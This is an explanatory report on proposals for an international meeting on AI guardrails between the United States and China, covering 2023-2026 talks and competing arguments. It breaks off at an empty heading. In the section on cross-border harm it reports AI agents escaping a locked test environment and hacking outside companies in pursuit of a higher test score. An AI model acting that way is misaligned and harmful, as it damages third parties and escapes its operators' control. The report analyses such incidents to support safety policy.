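# Proposals for an international meeting on AI guardrails with the United States and China, and the obstacles to scientific cooperation on AI safety

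## What is proposed, and where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

An international meeting on AI guardrails is a proposed gathering at which governments would agree on limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One or more governments would convene it, and officials would attend with leading scientists from the United States, China and the other countries that build advanced AI. They would produce an agreed text, or at least start a process that continues until there is one. Scientists, heads of AI companies and former officials have proposed versions of the meeting. They disagree about how strict the limits should be and how many countries should take part, and some of their critics want Washington to secure its lead before negotiating.

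The limits would apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies dominate that field, so an agreement that left out either country would fail to cover many of these models.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who head the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. They said AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules for it. Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Calling an international meeting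 is one way for governments to get such rules written.

### What "guardrails" can mean

In this debate, guardrails are agreed limits on how developers build, test and release AI and on what anyone may do with it. They can be anything from a statement of principle to a binding cap, and nuclear diplomacy has produced both. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan used those words in 1984, and a joint US-Soviet statement repeated them in 1985 (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). That statement does not require any country to give up warheads. By contrast, New START, the treaty that expired in February 2026, capped the strategic nuclear arms that the United States and Russia could deploy. Such a cap is worth little without verification,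 meaning ways for each party to check that the other is complying.

Most proposals for AI fall somewhere between a declaration and a treaty. Two governments can exchange technical practice without negotiating a text. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) prefer this approach to a deal modelled on arms control. Governments can also promise to warn each other when something goes wrong, or agree on a red line, meaning a capability or use of AI that they will never build or allow. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would set one.

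Politicians use the word "guardrail" more loosely than this. On 24 September President Donald Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice, which enforces American law. Eight weeks later he announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to put some "joint guardrails" in place (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). An announcement that two leaders have agreed on guardrails therefore reveals very little about what they agreed to until someone publishes the terms.

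### Who does the talking

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who can commit their governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as academics and retired officials, who speak only for themselves and can suggest ideas that a serving diplomat could not. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts.

Track 2 talks on AI between the two countries began before any of the official ones. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, according to the center's report *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). As part of this work, each side has published three reports on AI terms.

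The proposed meeting would fall between Track 1 and Track 1.5. Governments would convene it and own the result, as in Track 1, but working scientists would need to take part, as in Track 1.5. The official record so far covers Track 1 talks.

### From Bletchley to Beijing, 2023 to mid-2026

The closest and earliest precedent for the proposal is the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They resolved to work together on understanding those risks, but accepted no limit on what anyone could build. The summit did show that Beijing would send a delegation to such a meeting and sign a common text with Washington.

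Later that month President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI, and the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, lists the subjects as the risks of the technology, its global governance and other matters of mutual concern. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at the Tsinghua center, considers that meeting the start of AI as a standing item in dialogue between the two governments. His view is generous, because the two countries then held no formal dialogue on AI for two years, as his colleague Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, points out in Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the Geneva meeting stalled.

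The one specific commitment of the Biden years came outside that dialogue. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment covered only that decision and included no way to verify compliance. But it is a written limit on the use of AI that both presidents endorsed, which makes it a useful standard for judging what Trump and Xi have said since.

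Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The concern both governments acknowledged was misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Guo's announcement did not set a date, level or agenda. By July, Asia Times (2026) was reporting that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. The two sides are adversaries on intellectual property, so the planned agenda mixed shared and opposing interests.

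### September 2026: one agreement in two texts

Teams under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September for an eighth round of trade consultations, to prepare Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said that the American side had proposed a mechanism for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that touched national security.

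In public, the two presidents seemed to describe the talks differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Roytburg reports, Xi stood next to him at the White House and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Xi's phrase commits China to nothing specific, but it is hard to read as support for leaving things where they are.

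The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published a list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day. AI is seventh on the Chinese list. The American wording below is as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

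| | White House, quoted by The Korea Times | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
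| Terminology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | No item on terminology |

The texts match in substance. Both governments agreed to exchange views and set up a channel, and neither passage limits AI or includes a role for scientists or any third country. The governments also did not define what event would trigger a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

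The two governments disagree over the name, but the disagreement matters less than it may seem. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and his administration now applies the new term to AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, but neither government has described the talks as limited to such systems, which would make them much narrower. Beijing has kept its own term. On 28 September Guo still spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The published texts do not show whether Xi accepted the American term for American documents only or the White House claimed more agreement than it had.

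China's commerce ministry said on 28 September that Chinese Vice-Premier He and US Treasury Secretary Bessent, who head the two sides' trade talks, would lead the AI dialogue under the existing trade consultation mechanism. They had already held the first session and would hold the next before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both are senior enough to commit their governments, and the possible subjects Bessent listed are serious: uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. But the arrangement puts AI on the same schedule as tariffs and farm purchases, and leaves it to people who mainly work on trade. The proposed international meeting would be built around technical expertise, which the September texts do not provide for.

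The summit brought no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. Separately from the AI channel, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Four weeks later, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, went further than either text. He said on 23 October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That is close to the aim of the proposed meeting, although Wang did not specify a date or forum.

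### November 2026: what the leaders wrote down and what they only said

In remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". Pre-release testing appears in neither September text, so this was the most concrete programme either government had yet described. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

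Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese government's written account called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chip dispute. The article says the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, whereas in September both governments had written that they agreed to establish it. The softer phrase is the newspaper's, not a government's, but it is consistent with officials having shown no visible progress on the channel in eight weeks.

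Trump and Xi issued a second text that day, a "Declaration toward Peace" with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. It covers nuclear risk, United Nations reform, refined fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. It does not cover AI, although two of the three leaders govern the leading AI powers. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

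Everything else known about the AI discussions in Shenzhen comes from what American officials said afterwards. Trump told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but without destroying "trillions of dollars of value". He spoke of joint guardrails at a White House press conference on 20 November. The Epoch Times, which first ran Frudd's article, asked the White House for more detail on the agreement and had received no answer when it published.

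Bessent made the most specific claim, also on 20 November, in an interview with the business channel CNBC. He counted it among the major achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By his account, the two presidents agreed that people should "always be involved" when AI makes a military decision of any kind, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second wording is narrower. A drone that picks its own target during a battle already under way would violate the first but might well satisfy the second. Neither wording specifies what counts as involvement, so an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds could qualify.

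No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described, VOA reported the following week. As he described it, the agreement goes much further than the 2024 Biden-Xi statement because it covers military action in general, not only nuclear weapons. But his account is weaker evidence of a commitment, because it is one side's description in a television interview. The Chinese account's language about human control is compatible with what Bessent said, but it does not confirm a military agreement, because Xi had used almost the same words in September about AI in general.

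Nobody has published a definition of which decisions must stay in human hands under the understanding between Trump and Xi. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding, but warned that without such a definition, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations. He said China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. The United States is moving in the same direction. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Without a published definition, it is unclear whether such a command is consistent with what Trump and Xi agreed.

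### The missing session, and Miami

Both September texts pointed to another exchange on AI in November. In December, the Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and He, who were in charge of the exchange, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. It also reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear.

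The lack of reports does not prove that no exchange took place. Lower-ranking officials may have met without an announcement. The governments may also regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange; The Korea Times had suggested in September that the phrase "next exchange" pointed to the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen. However, that conversation lasted an hour and also had to cover Iran, energy and farm trade, which would have left little time to compare methods of testing AI models. Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that the measure of success was whether the leaders' earlier agreements turned into working arrangements. By early December, there was no public sign that the AI agreement had done so.

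The next opportunity is the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, which the United States will host in Miami in mid-December and where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) quotes sources who said Washington had cut down the G20's agenda and cast the event as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. Bessent and He will have more urgent business there than AI, because the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

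## The case for a government-backed international meeting

The agreements of September 2026 gave scientists and third countries no part in the talks between the United States and China. Supporters of broader talks argue roughly as follows, though few set out every step. An AI system can harm people outside the country where it was built, so a government that regulates only its own companies leaves its citizens exposed to foreign systems. Companies will not slow down by themselves, because each expects a rival to overtake it. Scientists can identify the dangers but, unlike governments, cannot require anyone to act, so governments should call the meeting.

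The argument depends mostly on the claim that a country cannot protect itself through national regulation alone. If it could, it could use the same laws to stop its companies from racing, and it would have little reason to negotiate. The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because governments can meet without reaching an agreement.

### Harm that crosses borders

Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), told an audience in Washington in April 2026, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." The transcript is in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

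The older form of this worry is misuse. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an argument by two academics, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, that a cyberattack shutting down large parts of Chinese manufacturing would hit the whole world much as the COVID pandemic did. Chinese and Western scientists who met in London in 2026 predicted that within a year, by mid-2027, people with very little technical skill would be able to mount some cyberattacks that only states can carry out now, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua University IIIS, 2026).

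Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it, was mostly a theoretical worry until the summer. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents acted autonomously, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its internal models had also hacked third parties, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington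 think tank.

The think tank makes these incidents a central part of its case for talks with China. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, calling the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds the long gap in official talks remarkable given the growing number of incidents.

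The July breaches are good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents during a test and that outsiders can be harmed as a result. They are weaker evidence that the danger crosses borders, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and all three companies have their headquarters in the United States. Agents with access to the open internet could presumably have reached a firm in Lyon or Shenzhen just as easily, since a server's location makes little difference to a hacker. But that is an inference, and incidents at two American developers don't show how well Chinese developers contain their own agents.

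American state legislators have used the same events to argue for domestic rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". An American rule on how companies must isolate their tests would address the cause of the July breaches without help from any foreign government. Anyone who cites the Hugging Face incident to argue for an international meeting therefore has to explain why such a rule would not be enough.

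### Why national rules leave a gap

The best argument for a meeting involves open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them. Many of the leading ones are Chinese. If Washington banned one at home, a criminal in a third country could still download it, remove its safeguards and use it against an American hospital. MacCarthy and Schonander point to an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did, a weakness that American regulators cannot make its developer fix.

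American policy in 2026 widened the gap. The government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which kept them off the market for weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Yet according to the Center for American Progress, the administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished framework for reviewing new releases after American technology companies objected to action against those models. Chinese models therefore face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones. The exemption shows that a government can restrain its own companies and still leave its citizens exposed to comparable foreign products, though it does not prove that national rules must fail, since Washington could reverse it at any time.

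Beijing likewise has no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears any Chinese one. It argues that this gives Beijing a selfish reason to talk, because a rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. This is an American think tank's guess about Chinese thinking, but it explains why the center believes talks can begin without trust, on mutual self-interest alone. Chinese officials do accept the general premise. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said in September, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

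That claim is too strong as stated. Governments acting alone can protect hospitals and power grids against attacks from anywhere, which the scientists in London listed among their priorities. The Center for American Progress recommends that the United States publish some research on controlling AI even if China gives nothing in return, because Chinese developers might build it into models that people download worldwide. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so strict national laws in both countries would cover most of the danger without a meeting. The obstacle to such laws is that each government expects the other to restrain itself less, and this is the main reason an international agreement is needed.

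### Why companies do not slow down alone

The companies are in a similar position, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if they all slowed down, but each does better by keeping its pace, whatever the others do, so none slows down. Axios reported that after the July breach, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

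Employees of the companies made the same argument in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. Its signatories believe AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow this down alone. More than 1,300 people eventually signed. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the letter.

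Later events only partly support this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after their agents broke into outside systems, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. So a company can stop alone for a short time, but nobody has tested whether one could stop for a year. The US government could also end a race among American companies without an international meeting, because it has the power to restrain all of them at once, as it showed when it kept Anthropic's models off the market. The race requires an international solution only if foreign rivals are close enough behind to benefit from an American delay.

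Treasury Secretary Bessent argued against slowing down on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason depends on what China does, and the Center for American Progress points out that Chinese cooperation could in principle change the calculation. It also acknowledges that Washington might refuse to slow down even then.

The companies' position may also be self-serving, since an executive who says that only governments can solve the problem has an excuse for not acting first. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, told a Washington conference in September that technology executives' talk of caution was insincere, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. It is harder to suspect a thousand ordinary employees of insincerity, because their pay and prospects depend on their employers'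 growth.

### From scientists' warnings to a government's invitation

Scientists have warned about advanced AI for years but have been unable to make governments act. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three years later Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said the US Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the risk. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said his field was in "acute crisis" because governments had done so little, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

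Governments can reply that the warnings are hard to act on. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the collapse of civilisation is more likely than that if AI stays unregulated. These are personal judgments, and an official cannot derive a legal limit from them. Xue Lan himself lists uncertainty about the risks as the first reason international efforts have been ineffective. He also blames the speed at which the technology is developing and the rivalry between the major AI countries. A meeting could reduce the uncertainty by showing officials the evidence, but it would not slow the technology, and the countries attending would still be rivals.

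*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from company leaders already justify urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. But diplomats can work on a subject for years without producing law. On 21 November, talks in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without human control ended with an agreement to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord. Tegmark complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The talks had a United Nations host, scores of governments and a majority that favoured working towards a treaty, all of which advocates of an AI meeting ask for. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists accused military powers, including Russia and the United States, of blocking stronger language.

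Advocates can answer that an army may gain from an autonomous weapon, and so has a reason to refuse limits, whereas no government gains from an AI system that escapes its operators. That seems right about loss of control itself, but it is less convincing about the steps that would prevent it, because the leading country would give something up by accepting slower development and outside inspection. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, the best argument for meeting earlier is that governments would have a draft ready when the crisis came.

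### The proposals compared

The published proposals share much of this reasoning but call for quite different things. The oldest, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), appeared days before the Bletchley summit and took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as its model. Its seven authors included Amodei and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The panel would regularly assess what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what risks followed. It would keep companies' secrets and have no regulatory power, so that companies and governments would trust it with detailed information. Such a panel could supply a negotiating meeting with facts, but it could not replace the meeting.

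The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), its supporters came from economics, human rights and diplomacy as well as AI science. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks.

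The letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks Washington to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, which it says the world lacks. It does not ask for a pause or specify who should take part in the effort. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* names ten of the signatories' employers, none of them Chinese. The letter therefore shows that people at Western companies would welcome coordination, but not whether their Chinese counterparts would.

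Other proposals were written for particular summits. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, MacCarthy and Schonander called for a dialogue between the two governments' technical experts to build a common understanding of AI's possible harms and the countermeasures, without negotiating specific outcomes. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published recommendations on military AI. Jiang wanted a rule that AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different practices, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

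| Proposal | Who would convene | Who would take part | Agenda | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman and colleagues, October 2023 | Left open | Experts from around the world | AI capabilities, trends and risks | Regular assessments, no rules |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments | Governments | Unacceptable risks | Enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, May 2026 | United States and China | Government technical experts | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Common understanding, no negotiated text |
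| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | An international effort with American support | Left open | How to control the pace of automated AI development | Technical and governance tools |
| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | United States and China | Officials, scientists, companies and safety groups | Loss of control, and when to slow down | Five deliverables, including a regular working group |

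The Center for American Progress made the most detailed of these proposals, and the one closest to a working meeting. It recommended that the two governments set up an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings and agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI rather than ordinary commercial competition. That phrase came from a post by China's state broadcaster that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's terms. A regular working group would then discuss how to pace development and look into a Chinese suggestion of joint testing. Both countries would publish their research on keeping AI under control, and their presidents would issue a joint statement on the danger of losing that control.

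Of the five items, Washington and Beijing accepted only the red phone, which requires the least of them. It appears in the September texts as the incident channel.

Other governments have been more willing to hold meetings. On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a remote meeting of governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to disclose known risks and plan how to shut down their models, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Two weeks later the United Nations and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown, where Guterres made his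 appeal. He wants the framework in place by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*), though he leaves office at the end of December. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (dpa-AFX) reports that 18 heads of state and government had signed Macron's text by the time of the summit.

A willing government can evidently convene a meeting on AI safety without much trouble, but getting American and Chinese officials to attend and accept a limit is harder. Britain may be the next to try. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027, and the United States and China are both members.

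### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026 Sanders held a small, unofficial version of the proposed meeting in the US Capitol. Tegmark and Krueger spoke alongside two Chinese guests who joined by video, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. All four agreed that prominent warnings about AI, such as Hinton's, were not exaggerated. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, common standards and risk monitoring, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG. The university called the event a joint warning, but it listed points of agreement among the speakers, not a signed text.

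Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for inviting scientists from China. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China", as quoted in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Five months later Bessent was leading AI talks with a Chinese vice-premier. Those talks weaken any objection to discussing AI safety with China at all, though he may see no contradiction, since a minister negotiating for his government is doing something different from a senator giving Chinese academics a platform.

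Sanders has since gone much further than the panel. In September he urged Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Few other advocates ask for as much, so critics who treat every call for a meeting as a call for a ban are attacking the most ambitious proposal.

### What science leaders would add

Two ministers can agree to warn each other of a "genuine security threat", but only scientists who test AI models can advise them which test result should count as one. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs components for American nuclear weapons, argues in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) that including more technical experts in unofficial and semi-official talks would help the two sides identify problems and solutions. It says American national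 laboratories should play a key part. Sandia would get some of that work, but its reasoning is sound. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that American and Soviet experts collaborated on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection during the Cold War. They suggest that today's experts could compare ways of red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to see whether it will, for example, help someone build a weapon.

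Leading Chinese scientists also have access to their own government. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Xue, Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). If an American convinces one of them, that scientist can take the argument to officials in Beijing.

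Critics consider the same posts a reason to keep these scientists out. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) described Xue and Zeng as officials linked to China's science ministry. It quoted Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who said Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" when they discuss AI's harms. Both sides have a point, because scientists with these ties can convey warnings to the Chinese government and that government's position to Washington. A commentary in Fortune (2024) proposed instead inviting at most two dozen scientists from all the key countries, chosen for their independence from governments and companies. Such a group might win more public trust, but it would have less influence over policymakers, which a meeting meant to produce a government text probably needs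 more than public trust.

Contacts between scientists also tend to survive changes in diplomatic relations. The group that met in London has held five meetings since October 2023, most of them while the official American-Chinese dialogue on AI was dormant. In *International AI safety dialogues*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that publishing a summary after such meetings lets each side know that the other's experts are worried too. Otherwise, developers in both countries might skip safety measures because they assume the other side would never match them.

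Advocates seldom say which Chinese institutions they would invite. The Center for American Progress would include "scientists" in its working group but does not say who should choose them. One institution they could invite is the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies. In April 2026, 16 of its member societies, in fields such as computer science, automation and AI, called for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the association said the initiative was meant to help build academic consensus across the world. The association could be a natural counterpart for an American body such as the National Academies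 of Sciences. Its backing would carry more institutional weight than the signatures of a few well-known professors, though its representatives might be less candid.

### What government backing would add

Government backing would give the meeting authority. An agreement among Sanders's panellists would bind nobody, whereas officials can sign a text and instruct their agencies to carry it out. A host government also controls visas, so it can make sure the scientists it wants can attend in person.

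A government-backed meeting can also offer legal cover. Now that the United States has applied export controls to AI models as well as chips, an American researcher needs to know what she may lawfully tell a Chinese colleague about a restricted model. Companies also face a problem with competition law, because rivals that agree among themselves to slow down can look like a cartel. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating the pace of AI development. A government can clarify the rules or grant an exemption, which no scientific society can do.

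AI companies hold the best evidence about dangerous AI behaviour, and governments are better placed than academics to get them to share it. The Center for American Progress suggested that the American side open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions. OpenAI's engineers could give that briefing at a scientific conference, but only if the company volunteered. At an official meeting, the US government could press OpenAI to take part, and could decide beforehand which details would help a hacker more than they would help a Chinese safety researcher.

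Government backing makes the meeting vulnerable to the two governments' other disputes. The Center for American Progress worried that American officials would spend the September talks complaining about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and that Chinese officials would respond by complaining about chip controls. Either government could also cancel a meeting to punish the other over trade. If the two governments will not engage seriously, the think tank wants other countries, companies and civil society to continue the discussions until they do.

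## The case for keeping the American lead first

Some officials and analysts in Washington think the proposed meeting would leave the United States worse off. They expect China to use the talks to obtain American technology, then sign promises that nobody can check. They also expect American companies to obey the new rules and Chinese companies to ignore them, so the United States would lose its lead in AI. They believe that lead protects Americans better than an agreement could.

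Few advocates of keeping the American lead first oppose all contact with Beijing. In *The Trump–Xi Summit* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised Trump to treat his May visit as a "compliance checkpoint". It warned that China bargains over small matters while avoiding concessions on its strategic priorities, and it listed the theft of American technology among the subjects Washington should refuse to negotiate. Others would negotiate about AI, but only once the American lead is large enough to make China accept limits.

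### What China wants from talks

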